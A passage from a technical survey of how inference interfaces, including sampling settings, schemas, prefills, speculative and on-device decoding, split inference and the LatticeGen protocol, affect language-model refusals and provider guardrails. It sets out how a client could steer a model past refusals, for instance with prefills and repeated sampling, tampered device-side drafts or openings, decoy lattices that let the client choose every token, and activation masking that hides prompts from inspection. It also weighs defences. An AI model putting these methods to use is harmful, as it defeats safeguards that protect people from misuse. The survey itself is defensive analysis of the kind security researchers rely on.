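Most of what remains comes from refusals that the list doesn't cover, such as a change of subject or an objection to the question. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed 20% of greedy refusals, and about a fifth of the resulting samples did not refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, it missed 2.5%, but 40% of the resulting samples did not refuse. A model that refuses less reliably under sampling needs a more complete list.

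All these figures measure refusals, and losing a refusal doesn't always produce a harmful reply. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and the gate makes those cases slightly worse, because a user who raises the temperature now gets the same mistaken refusal nearly every time. High temperature seems to rarely turn harmless answers into harmful ones. Among prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

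### Formats with no room for a refusal

A schema or grammar works like the forbidden token in the first table, except that the server recalculates which tokens are permitted at every step. Because models normally refuse in prose, a constraint that permits only structured data can prevent a refusal.

According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the server turns a developer's schema into a grammar and samples only tokens that fit it, but a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The text of a refusal may not match the required format, and the response carries a stop reason that marks it as a refusal. A program that expects valid data has to check the stop reason before it reads the reply, and the customer is still billed for the tokens. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for the model's refusal message, so software can tell a refusal from data without interpreting the text.

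A provider could build such an exit by adding a refusal as a permitted alternative to every grammar. This adds little overhead, but if the grammar permits the refusal only at the start, a model that has begun to fill in the fields can no longer refuse. Alternatively, the server could check whether the model refuses in a short trial before the grammar applies, much as the refusal gate does. This would add a few per cent to the response time if the gate's timings carried over, but Howard and colleagues designed and tested the gate for temperature, so its accuracy here is unknown. A guardrail on the finished reply adds delay but doesn't depend on the model being able to refuse.

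The client writes the schema, including its field names, descriptions and permitted values. A guardrail that checks only the prompt would miss anything harmful in the schema, so it should check both. Anthropic gives the model a description of the required format as an extra instruction, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests can at least take that description into account.

Some restrictions with other purposes also limit what a client can impose. Anthropic rejects schemas that refer to themselves, allows at most 24 optional fields across a request and abandons any schema that takes more than 180 seconds to compile. It says the size and time limits are meant to keep compilation fast. It also doesn't let a client combine a prefill with a JSON schema.

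Tools raise a similar problem. A tool is a function in the developer's software that the model can call, for example to save a record, and some interfaces let the client force a call. The model must then write the call's inputs when it might otherwise have written a refusal. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for such requests, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. The developer can still attach a strict schema to a tool, but the model decides whether to call it and can always reply in prose instead. The developer again loses a guarantee, and can only ask for the call in the instructions. Separate safety classifiers, which do not depend on the output format, can also decline requests to this model.

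OpenAI also offers a moderation setting that scores or blocks unsafe prompts and replies. It helps developers deal with misuse by their users, but a developer who wants to misuse the model can leave it off.

### Whether hiding probabilities is enough

A developer who uses a model to sort customer complaints can use the returned token probabilities to identify uncertain cases and send them to a person. But the probabilities also show how close the model came to producing a different token, and client software can use that information to steer the model's output.

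A provider can stop returning token probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, found that four models could still be steered towards harmful replies when the client saw only text, but this took many calls. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, one reply of at most 80 tokens took 283 calls on average when the software intervened selectively and 4,000 when it intervened at every step.

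Hiding the token probabilities still lowered the average harm score on Qwen3-32B. On a scale of 1 to 5, the score was 4.06 when the software steered with the real probabilities and 3.03 when it had only text. A customer who makes hundreds of nearly identical calls for one short paragraph is also easy to notice, at least for a provider that monitors accounts and not just single requests.

The method needs an interface that will continue a partial reply supplied by the client (a prefill). Wang and colleagues conclude that withholding probabilities may not be enough where a client can both sample repeatedly and supply a prefill. Banning prefills is a more important defence than hiding probabilities because it removes a condition that the method depends on, however well the model itself resists.

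Providers also have reason to restrict probabilities because these leak facts about the model. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a fixed matrix to produce the logits. If the vector has 5,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 logits can vary in only 5,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough full distributions can work out the length of the vector, which many companies keep secret, and learn something about the matrix. Probabilities also make it easier to train an imitation of the model, since they carry more information than the chosen token alone. Returning only the top 20 probabilities reduces the leak, but less so if the client can also set biases, which change which tokens make the list.

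### Which settings remain

The most capable hosted models no longer accept several of these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and requests for token probabilities unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. Developers can do that on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore never accept these settings. The guide doesn't list token bias among the parameters to remove, and OpenAI's reference page warns only that support varies by model. All of these models still support schemas.

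Anthropic has also restricted client control over sampling. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request changes temperature, top_p or top_k from the default, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 can also return this error. In August 2026, Anthropic removed the three settings from the main methods of its Python library. Schemas work on all Claude models.

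The Chinese company Moonshot AI doesn't let clients change temperature or top_p on Kimi K2.6, one of its older models, and allows only one reply per request. OpenAI's interface permits up to 128. Moonshot's one-reply limit doesn't stop a client from sending the same prompt again, but it makes repeated sampling slower and easier to notice.

Safety may not be the main reason for these restrictions. OpenAI's restriction depends on whether the model reasons before it answers, and some models accept the settings again once reasoning is off, which suggests a technical motive. The release notes do describe one safeguard that depends on sampling. Anthropic marks the text of several models with a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies it as machine-written, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the watermark may be missing if the client has changed the sampling settings. The watermark presumably works by slightly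 altering which tokens the server picks, so changing the sampling settings can disrupt it.

A refusal gate is of little use to a provider that has removed the temperature setting. It is more useful to companies that host open models and still let customers set the temperature. Howard and colleagues tested the gate on open models.

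## Running a draft model or part of the model on the user's device

Some designs run part of the computation on the user's phone, watch or laptop, whereas changing the temperature or supplying a schema leaves all of it on the server. The device may run a small model that predicts the large model's output, or it may run a few layers of the large model itself. In some designs, the device also makes the final choice of some tokens.

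### Drafting and checking

A large model writes one token per pass, and moving the model's weights out of memory takes up much of each pass. A server can therefore check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to write one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias made T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, two to three times faster this way in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022).

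Let p(x) be the large model's probability for a token x and q(x) the draft model's. The server goes through the draft in order:

1. It accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
2. If it rejects x, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q) and discards the rest of the draft.
3. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model's own distribution.

In the earlier example, the large model gives 99% to a refusing opening and 1% to an answering one. A draft model with little safety training might give them 40% and 60%.

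When the draft is the refusal, which happens in 40% of cases, p/q is above 1 and the server always accepts. When the draft is the answer, the server accepts it with probability 0.01/0.60, or one in sixty, which accounts for 1% of all cases. In the remaining 59%, the server rejects the answer and always replaces it with the refusal, because only the refusal token is assigned a higher probability by the large model than by the draft model. The reply therefore opens with a refusal 40% + 59% = 99% of the time, the same rate as if the large model had written it alone.

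For any pair of models, a token x enters the reply by acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which add up to p(x). An unsafe draft model therefore doesn't make the system less safe, but it does make it slower, because the server rejects more of its proposals. If the server accepts each draft token with probability α, a draft of γ tokens yields an average of (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens per pass. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is about 3.7.

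Relaxed verification gains speed by accepting more drafts. One version, LossySD, adds a constant to the acceptance probability, which lets the draft model's weaker safety training affect what the user gets. If the constant is 0.1, the server accepts a draft that starts to answer a harmful request 11.7% of the time instead of 1.7%, and 7% of replies start with an answer instead of 1%.

### What relaxed checking costs

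Developers usually judge relaxed methods by speed and by scores on ordinary tasks. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested these methods against attacks. They ran six relaxed methods at a range of settings, with Qwen3-0.6B drafting for Qwen3-8B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama drafting for an 8-billion-parameter one. The security tests were 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, in which text inside the input is meant to override the user's task. The usefulness tests covered programming and school maths.

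To put the tests on one scale, they counted the draft model's score alone as 0% and the large model's as 100%.

| | Security retained | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exact verification | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Qwen, relaxed (average) | 74.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama, exact verification | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama, relaxed (average) | 71.9% | 86.6% |

In theory, exact verification loses nothing. The loss of a few per cent probably comes from rounding in the computation and from small test sets. But exact verification lost about as much usefulness as security, so the wide gap in the relaxed rows comes from the relaxation.

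Jailbreaks worked on Qwen3-8B 10.5% of the time when it ran alone and about 26% of the time on average under relaxed verification. For the larger Llama model, the rate rose from 8.5% to about 34%. Security began to decline when the server accepted around 30% of draft tokens, but for several methods usefulness didn't decline until around 70%. A developer who tuned such a system only on maths and code could therefore pass 30% without noticing the decline in security.

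MARS accepts a draft token only if it is the large model's first choice or a close second. It kept 99.3% of Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks, but ran jailbreak prompts only 1.13 times as fast as ordinary decoding. SpecCascade ran them 1.6 times as fast, but kept 56.6% of the resistance.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap with a bound on how far relaxation can move a test score:

|change in score| ≤ Σₜ TVₜ · Iₜ

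TVₜ measures how far the relaxed rule's distribution at position t departs from the large model's. Iₜ is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the expected score. Iₜ was estimated by trying several likely tokens at a position, having the large model finish the reply several times from each, and comparing the average scores. On the security tests, Iₜ was high for the first few tokens and low afterwards, as one would expect from shallow alignment. On maths and code it was spread more evenly, since a mistake anywhere can spoil the answer. TVₜ was also largest at the start of the reply, so relaxation does the most damage at the positions where refusals are easiest to undo.

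The proposed remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of the reply and the relaxed rule to the rest. With L = 1, Qwen regained 27 percentage points of its resistance to jailbreaks, but Llama regained only 4. With L = 4, Llama regained 32 points, and jailbreak success fell to about 6% on Qwen and 8% on Llama, no higher than when the large models ran alone. The average speed on those prompts barely changed. Raising L to 8 gave almost the same gains and made the system slightly slower.

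The right value of L depends on the model, and Zhang and colleagues recommend finding it with a small calibration test. Results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model support this advice. SecureSD raised the model's retained resistance to prompt injection from 51% to 96%, but its resistance to jailbreaks only from 57% to 69%.

An attacker who knows about SecureSD might try to delay the harmful part of the reply until the strict checking has ended. On Qwen, with L set to 12, SecureSD still raised the share of these prompt injections that failed from 41.5% to 60.5%, close to the 62.5% for the large model alone. Strict checking at the start seems to help even after it ends, because the draft model more often proposes tokens that don't fit a reply that has begun safely, so the server rejects more of them.

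In all of these experiments, the provider ran both models, and the attackers could only send prompts through a public interface and read the replies. The study therefore shows how a provider can weaken its own safeguards for the sake of speed, but it did not test what happens when an attacker controls the client and writes the draft.

### When the user's device writes the draft

In a growing number of research designs, the draft model runs on the user's device and the large model checks its output in the cloud. *CGSpec* (2026), for example, schedules a cloud server's checks for many clients, each with its own draft model. How much an attacker who controls a device could gain depends on how the server decides which draft tokens to accept.

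Under greedy decoding, the device sends only the draft tokens, and the server accepts those that match the large model's most likely token. If the device sends any other token, the server corrects it and the reply takes longer.

Sampling is harder to protect, because the acceptance rule needs the draft model's distribution q, which only the device has. Sending all of q for every token takes a lot of bandwidth, so in *AsymSpec* (2026) the device reports only the token and its probability under q. The server cannot directly check that probability. Since the server accepts a token x with probability p(x)/q(x), a device that understates q(x) raises the acceptance rate.

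Verifying the reported probability would not be enough, because the proof also assumes that the device drew the token at random from q. Suppose the draft model is as cautious as the large one, and both give the answering opening a probability of 1%. A device that proposes this opening every time can truthfully report 1%, and under the acceptance rule the server will always accept it. SecureSD would not help, since its strict phase uses the same formula.

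A server can close the gap by ignoring q. It draws its own token from p, the large model's distribution, and accepts the draft token only if the two match, so the reply follows p whatever the device sends. In the first example, this would lower the acceptance rate only from 41% to 40.2%. The drop is much larger when many tokens are plausible. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same ten tokens, the acceptance rate would fall from 100% to 10%.

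The device can also gain control if it draws the replacement for a rejected token or keeps the record of the reply. *Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) describes a system called DSSD, in which the server sends its full distribution to the device after a rejection, because the replacement depends on both p and q. If the device then draws the replacement, it can pick any token. In *SpecRelay* (2026), the server compares the text a draft builds on with the tokens it has already committed, so it can detect whether the device has changed them. A server that accepted the device's version of the earlier text without checking it would in effect be accepting a prefill.

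Providers have little reason to take these risks for speed alone. Lyu and colleagues show that if the server has room for both models, running both there is faster than waiting for each draft to cross the network. Drafting on the device is faster than using a server that does no drafting, but only under narrow conditions. For example, if the large model takes 50 milliseconds per token, the device takes 10, each draft has five tokens and the acceptance rate is 70%, the round trip must take less than 47 milliseconds. If the large model takes only 20 milliseconds per token, drafting on the device is slower even with no network delay.

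The better argument for drafting on the device is capacity. A server that no longer drafts can serve 1 + γt_d/t_v times as many users, where t_d is the time to draft one token and t_v the time to check a whole draft. In the 50-millisecond case, that doubles the number. Closed commercial services don't offer an interface that only verifies drafts, so for now their customers cannot use the method. (POST, a cryptographic version of drafting, belongs to a separate line of research.)

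### A device that writes the first words

In speculative decoding, the user sees only text that the large model has checked. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that check for the opening of the reply. A model with 8 to 30 million parameters, small enough for a smartwatch or smart glasses, writes the first four to eight words. The device displays them immediately, and a cloud model continues the reply. On a small test computer, the first token appeared after 45 milliseconds, whereas a cloud service can take from 0.2 to more than 5 seconds.

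The cloud model cannot take back the opening, but it is instructed to correct a bad one. It corrected 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings. In one case, a user asked how to pirate music. The device began a sentence about the best way to get individual tracks, and the cloud model finished it by recommending that the user buy them legally.

Cheng and colleagues also tried 80 prompts that a model should not answer directly, with their 28-million-parameter model on the device and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B in the cloud. The device model refused 31 of them. For 33 of the other 49, the cloud model made the reply harmless. In the remaining 16, a fifth of the total, neither model appears to have prevented a problem. The test doesn't show whether the device model's openings made harmful replies more likely, because there are no results for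 the cloud model answering the same prompts alone.

The device in this test sent whatever its small model wrote, but a user who altered the software could remove the 31 local refusals and replace the other openings with ones chosen to encourage compliance. The 33 successful recoveries are weak evidence of how the cloud model would handle those openings. The prefill experiments are a closer guide, but an imperfect one, because Cheng and colleagues seem to give the opening to the cloud model as part of its instructions, so the model still writes the start of its own turn, unlike a model that receives a prefill.

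Their design also allows a simple defence. They point out that the small model needs little enough compute to run in the cloud as well, so the server can either receive the opening from the device or reproduce it. They leave the choice to convenience, but reproducing it is safer. If both copies of the small model decode greedily, they should write the same words, and the server can continue from the words its own copy wrote. A tampered device could then change what its own screen shows, but not the text that the large model continues.

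### Part of the large model on the device

When the device drafts text, the server still receives the conversation because it needs the text to check the draft. Split inference is meant to hide the conversation from the server. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of internal numbers, called activations, into another. The device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs most of the model.

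Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, also keeps the last layers on the device. With Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the generation loop runs like this:

1. The device converts the latest token into numbers and runs the first two layers.
2. It sends the result, about 8 kilobytes per token, to the server.
3. The server runs the 28 middle layers and sends back its own result.
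4. The device runs the last two layers, computes the next-token distribution and picks a token.

The server never receives a token. Over a connection with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, the system produced around 9 tokens per second. The user's graphics card could have run the whole model alone at about 39 tokens per second, so the arrangement makes sense only for models too large for the device.

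The device picks the token in step 4, so it has the same freedom as the LMQL software described earlier. Adding a draft model does not restore the provider's control. *A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes HAT, a system in which the device drafts several tokens, the server processes their activations together, and the device compares the large model's choices with its own draft. HAT cut the time between tokens by 41% to 77% compared with other split designs. But the comparison runs on the user's device, so an altered device can skip it.

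In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the device samples one token and drafts the next few. The large model in the cloud checks the drafts, but the device has still chosen the token before them.

The provider keeps control of decoding if the device holds only the model's first layers, a split studied by Fan and Wang (2026) in *What Does the Server See?*. The server then computes the probabilities, picks each token and has the reply as text, so decoding rules and guardrails on the reply work normally. This split hides only the prompt from the server, and doesn't hide it very well.

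### Recovering text from activations

To test how much the server could learn, Cunningham trained a small neural network to predict each token from its activations. The network predicted 58.8% of tokens correctly with two layers on the device before the split, 44.3% with four, 44.8% with six and 34.8% with eight. The test set had only 221 tokens and results varied by about ten points between runs, so the difference between the four- and six-layer results is not meaningful. The network also processed each token in isolation and was trained on fewer than 900 examples, so a better attack would recover more.

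These figures are based on the assumption that the server doesn't have the weights of the layers on the device. For a public model such as Mistral 7B, that holds only if the user has privately retrained those layers. Fan and Wang assume that the server does have the weights. Their server starts from random inputs, runs them through its own copy of the device's layers and adjusts them until the activations match the ones it received. It then looks up the nearest real tokens. With five layers on the device, this recovered at least 98% of prompt tokens on average for every Qwen3 model they tried, and between 92% and 99% for the Falcon3 models.

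This is a serious leak for a user who chose split inference to keep medical questions private, but a provider might use it to inspect prompts for jailbreak attempts. A provider that supplies the device's layers knows their weights, so the higher recovery rates apply. It may also be able to follow the reply, because the device runs each chosen token through the first layers and sends the activations to the server. The client already has that token by then, but the server can stop before computing the next one.

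One obstacle is that Fan and Wang's method is too slow to check every prompt before replying. They estimate that it takes 20 to 40 seconds on one graphics card for a prompt of 100 tokens, but their comparison with rival methods lists about seven minutes per prompt for Qwen3-8B, on a test set whose prompts average only 36 tokens. A provider could still use the method to examine a sample of conversations or an account that already looked suspicious.

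The server may not need to reconstruct the text to classify a request. Some of the guardrails described earlier use the model's internal state, and in a split model the server computes most of that state. A small classifier on the middle layers would add almost no delay. It could also work when the server lacks the device's weights, as long as the provider had examples to train it on.

A determined client can make its prompt harder to recover, since it controls what it sends. Fan and Wang designed PriPert, a defence for privacy-minded users that sets selected activations to zero. On the smallest Qwen3 model, removing 70% of them cut the share of recovered tokens from 98.5% to 14.5%. They report that the replies got only slightly worse. A jailbreaker could use the same tool to hide a prompt from inspection. It might not hide the prompt from a classifier, though, because the activations must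 still carry enough information for the server's layers to answer the request. Fan and Wang did not test whether harmful requests could still be detected, so this is a guess.

The method that lets a server recover text to check for jailbreaks also lets it read private prompts, such as a patient's questions. A provider that relied on this recovery for safety could no longer offer split inference as a way to keep prompts from the server. This conflict does not arise when the user runs an open model and only rents the server, as in Cunningham's experiments, because the company that owns the hardware has no safeguards of its own.

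## LatticeGen: the client picks the tokens and hides them among decoys

Split inference sends the server activations instead of text, but the server can often turn them back into text. LatticeGen sends text mixed with decoys. At every position, the client sends several tokens, only one of which belongs to the real conversation, without telling the server which. The protocol dates from 2023, and *LatticeGen* appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in June 2024.

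LatticeGen is meant to protect replies as well as prompts. Someone who asks a model to recommend a restaurant will probably go to the one it suggests, so a provider that reads the reply can guess where the user will be. Software on the user's machine handles the decoys, while the user types a prompt and reads the answer as usual. The researchers suggest publishing the software's source code so that anyone can check it, but this would also make the software easy to alter.

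### One round of the protocol

The server shares its vocabulary with the client and keeps everything else about the model private. N is the number of tokens the client sends for each position. G is the length of a "tail", the last few tokens before the one the model predicts. Each round has five steps.

1. The server adds the N tokens it has just received to a grid, the lattice, in which each column is one position in the text.
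2. It forms every possible tail by taking one token from each of the last G columns. There are N^G of them.
3. The model computes a next-token distribution for each tail, and the server sends them all to the client.
4. The client, which knows the true tail, samples the next true token from that tail's distribution.
5. The client chooses N − 1 decoys, shuffles them together with the true token using a private random seed, and sends the list.

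The prompt goes through the same rounds, except that in step 4 the client uses the prompt's next token instead of sampling one. The prompt's tokens are therefore also mixed with decoys.

With N = 2 and G = 4, the server returns 16 distributions for every token of text. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, these contain 512,000 probabilities. If the client and server agree in advance to sample only from the 50 most likely tokens, the server can send only those, or 800 entries in total.

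### Three rounds with one decoy

Suppose N is 2, G is 1 and the true text is "The doctor called". The client draws each decoy from the distribution that follows the previous decoy.

| Round | Distributions from the server | True token | Decoy | Client sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the start marker | The | A | A, The |
| 2 | After "A" and after "The" | doctor | train | doctor, train |
| 3 | After "doctor" and after "train" | called | left | left, called |

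The server now holds three pairs of words, which can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts, including "The doctor left" and "A train called". In general, a lattice with T positions contains N^T texts. The experiments used replies of up to 60 tokens, which gives up to about 10¹⁸ texts when N is 2 and 4 × 10²⁸ when N is 3.

These numbers overstate the protection because most of the combinations make little sense. The server can use its language model to rule out ones like "A train called".

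### Teaching the model to read a lattice

The server gives the model the whole lattice in a single row, followed by the tail to continue. In the example, the row reads "A The doctor train left called". A model trained on ordinary text would treat this as one garbled sentence, so the server has to fine-tune it first.

For each training text, the server builds a lattice with other randomly chosen texts as noise and shuffles every column. It then trains the model to predict the next true token, skipping the decoys because they have no correct next token within the true text. Since the true token can be anywhere in its column, the model learns to continue whichever tail the server attaches.

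The fine-tuned model receives the last G tokens exactly and everything before them as a mixture of true and decoy tokens. Even if it ignored the mixture, it would predict as well as a model that reads only the last G tokens. Increasing G improves the text, but the number of possible G-token sequences grows exponentially with G.

Because LatticeGen requires fine-tuning, clients can use it on a hosted model only if the provider supports it. The provider also needs a separate copy of the model for each lattice configuration.

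### How the server can search for the true text

*LatticeGen* calls the server "hypothetically malicious", but the server it studies is what is usually called semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives.

This server has saved every distribution it computed, so it can calculate how likely each path through the lattice is and search for the most likely one. Beam search does this efficiently by extending a small set of promising partial texts one token at a time. It defeats the simplest decoys, which are words similar in meaning to the true token. The client chooses each of these decoys separately, so only the true text forms a fluent path.

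In the "parallel" scheme, each series of decoys continues from its own earlier tokens, as in the table above, which gives the server a fluent alternative to the true text. The client draws decoys from only the 5 most likely tokens but draws the true text from the 50 most likely, so the decoys tend to form a more probable text than the true one. In the example, "A train left" might have a probability of 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.004, and "The doctor called" only 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0015. If no other path scores above 0.004, beam search returns the decoy.

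The server can respond by removing that result from the lattice and reading what remains. With N = 2, only "The doctor called" is left. With larger N, the server searches and removes the result N − 1 times. This repeated beam search exploits the decoys' high probability, which makes the search find them before the true text.

The researchers' recommended defence, the "mixing" scheme, sometimes draws a decoy from the true token's distribution. Suppose the third decoy continues "doctor" instead of "train" and is "smiled". If the search then picks "The doctor smiled", the remainder is "A train called", and neither is the true text. The client applies mixing at only 5% to 10% of positions in the reply and 20% of those in the prompt.

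The table shows the share of true tokens that the server recovered from Llama-2-7B. For repeated search, the share is for whichever of the server's N texts contains the most true tokens. It cannot average less than 1/N, because every true token is in one of the texts.

| Decoys | N = 2, one search | N = 2, repeated search | N = 3, one search | N = 3, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar words | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
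| Parallel | 14.5% | 87.0% | 12.2% | 75.1% |
| Mixing | 49.9% | 71.3% | 36.0% | 56.5% |

The results for a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, followed the same pattern, with 65.1% and 51.1% recovered under mixing and repeated search. The tests used 500 creative-writing prompts, four-token tails and a single machine that simulated both client and server.

### How much of the meaning stays hidden

The abstract of *LatticeGen* states that more than 50% of the meaning remains hidden, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore compares two texts by how similar their words are in a language model's internal representation, and gives identical texts a score of 1. The hidden share here is the amount by which the score falls short of 1.

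The table gives the mixing scheme's scores under repeated search and its effect on text quality. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Model | BERTScore of the best recovered text | Perplexity, ordinary → LatticeGen |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, N = 2 | 0.53 | 21.3 → 34.1 |
| OPT-1.3B, N = 3 | 0.39 | 21.3 → 35.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, N = 2 | 0.62 | 14.7 → 22.4 |
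| Llama-2-7B, N = 3 | 0.41 | 14.7 → 27.0 |

By this measure, the claim holds when N is 3 but not when N is 2, where 47% and 38% stay hidden. A BERTScore of 0.4 also probably doesn't mean that a reader would learn 40% of the content. An average over a whole reply is a poor guide to whether the server recovered the one word that matters, such as the name of an illness.

In a published example with N = 2, the model wrote a short story about visitors from space, and the server recovered two texts. One contained the story's opening sentences almost word for word, and the other contained the rest. Both texts score poorly because neither matches the whole story, but a person who read them side by side might well piece it together. The server doesn't know which parts are true, though, and the scores use the better-matching text as if it did. The researchers acknowledge that manual inspection could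 be a stronger attack than the ones they tested.

The sampling settings suggest another attack. Decoys come from the five most likely tokens after some tail, and the server knows all of these lists because it computed them. A token that appears on none of them is almost certainly a true token. The prompt would be especially exposed, since a person wrote it and many of its words would fall outside every top five. A client could draw decoys from a wider range, but they would then be less probable and less likely to divert the search. This attack follows from the protocol, but the paper does not test it.

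*Hidden No More* (2025) almost perfectly reconstructed prompts that related protocols hide by permuting the model's internal data, a method researchers had believed infeasible to reverse. The attack doesn't apply directly to LatticeGen, which shuffles tokens rather than internal data, but it is a reason to be cautious about protection that rests only on the failure of known attacks.

LatticeGen slows generation and makes replies follow the prompt less closely. With N = 2 and four-token tails, generation was 4.76 times slower on the graphics card the researchers used, though they expect a smaller slowdown on more powerful servers. Because the model sees a history mixed with decoys, they advise against using LatticeGen for tasks that need consistency or factual accuracy.

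LatticeGen also tests sending only a similar word in place of each true token, with no lattice. Perplexity on OPT-1.3B rose to 230, and replacing just half of the tokens still gave 200. The paper concludes that the true tokens have to reach the server in some form for the text to be good. This limits the user's privacy, but it also gives a guardrail some form of the true tokens to check.

### A client that wants to misuse the model

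*LatticeGen* is designed to protect the client from the server. It mentions the danger a client could pose to the server in one sentence of its limitations section: "sharing generation control with client could also endanger the server (e.g., jailbreaking)". The two papers it cites there are about attacking ChatGPT through prompts, not through control of decoding. *LatticeGen* proposes no defence against jailbreaking and includes no test of client misuse. Its broader-impact section discusses only privacy, and its appendices cover training, communication overhead and other privacy methods. Anyone assessing the danger therefore has to reason from the protocol's rules and experiments on other interfaces.

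A dishonest client would gain more control from LatticeGen than from assistant prefill, because it chooses every token and can pass over a refusal whenever one begins. With prefill, the server takes over after the opening, and the model may still refuse.

A ban on prefill would not help, because the server cannot detect where the prompt ends. The client sends the same kind of list whether the true token comes from the user, the model's distribution or some other source.

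The client also receives complete distributions, which show how likely the model is to refuse and what else it might write. When Wang and colleagues' software saw only text, it needed hundreds of calls to steer one short reply, and steering was more effective with the real probabilities. A LatticeGen server sends these probabilities routinely. With N = 2 and four-token tails, it sends 16 distributions per token, which would also help someone trying to copy the model.

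LatticeGen's remaining advantage for an attacker is concealment. A client that steers through LMQL still sends the server the whole text at every call, whereas with LatticeGen the provider would have to find the harmful text among the decoys.

It is uncertain how much harm this would cause. LatticeGen reduces the quality of the text, which makes it a poor source of instructions that have to be accurate, and the provider must choose to offer it. But the experiments used base models fine-tuned to write stories, so they don't show how a model trained to refuse would behave. Mixing the prompt with decoys could make a harmful request harder for the model to recognise, and fine-tuning on lattices could weaken its refusals further. A provider could include refusals in the fine-tuning data, but a client that picks the tokens could still avoid them.

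Later work does not necessarily address this threat. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Talaria, a system that hides both prompt and reply without decoys and leaves the model's output unchanged. They too assume that the client follows the protocol, and the misuse they guard against is an attempt to learn the model's weights. However, Talaria picks tokens inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area on the provider's machines that runs software the provider has approved. The user therefore has less freedom to alter the choice of tokens than with LatticeGen.

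### What a guardrail could check

If the client follows the protocol, the lattice contains every token of the true conversation. To invade the user's privacy, a server has to identify which tokens are true. A guardrail has an easier task, because it only has to detect whether any plausible path is harmful. The options below are possibilities that *LatticeGen* does not test.

The simplest option is to run the repeated search and pass all N recovered texts to an ordinary guardrail. Under the mixing scheme, the best text contained 51% to 71% of the true tokens, often in long unbroken stretches, and a classifier might recognise a harmful topic from that. But those figures come from clients that followed the published rules for choosing decoys, and a dishonest client could choose decoys to confuse the search.

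Decoys interfere less with a list of forbidden phrases, because the server can check for them without knowing which path is true. It finds a four-token phrase by checking whether the tokens appear in order in four neighbouring columns. With N = 2, four columns contain 16 combinations instead of one, which gives up to 16 times as many chances of an accidental match. A client can also avoid particular phrases by rewording.

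The provider could instead train a classifier to read lattices, much as it trains the model. The model's internal state must carry much information about the true text, or the model couldn't continue that text. The classifier would score each tail and raise an alarm if any score were too high. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless tails. With 16 tails, the false alarm rate would be 1% if the classifier always made the same mistake on every tail, and about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶) if the mistakes were independent. The real rate would probably be in between, because the tails share many tokens.

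After an alarm, the server can stop sending distributions. The client keeps the text it already has but can't use the model to extend it. Suspending the account would be harder to justify, since the flagged path might consist of decoys that the user never read. The provider couldn't rely on the client to say which tokens were true, because the server also computes continuations for the decoys, and a dishonest client can use any path as its real reply. A guardrail therefore has to treat every path as a possible real reply, so honest users will sometimes lose a reply because of their decoys.

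The server could also restrict what the client sends. If it returns only the 50 most likely tokens for each tail, it can reject any token not on these lists. Honest clients would pass this check during the reply, because under the parallel and mixing schemes both true tokens and decoys come from the server's distributions. The check cannot apply to the prompt, which users write themselves, so the server would have to insert its own token to mark the start of the reply. That would prevent the client from writing an arbitrary opening for the reply.

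However, a compliant opening is often among the 50 most likely tokens. In the earlier example, where an answering opening had a 1% chance, it is the second most likely. Honest sampling would also pick it about once in a hundred tries, so the server can't infer steering from a single occurrence. Four independent choices that unlikely in a row would happen by chance only once in a hundred million times, so the server might detect a client that kept steering this heavily. But the prefill experiments suggest that steering only the first few words can be enough. To rule out even one deliberate choice, the server would need cryptographic proof that the client had sampled as the protocol requires.

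## Secure two-party computation: Marill and POST

LatticeGen's privacy depends on the server being unable to tell the true text from the decoys. Secure two-party computation gives a stronger guarantee. The client and the server run the model together on numbers that look random to each of them, and cryptographers can prove that the server learns nothing about the text except incidental facts such as its length. The provider's weights also stay hidden from the client. However, the method is extremely slow. Marill and POST, two designs from 2024 and 2025, save time by moving work to the client. In both designs, the client also influences which tokens the model continues from.

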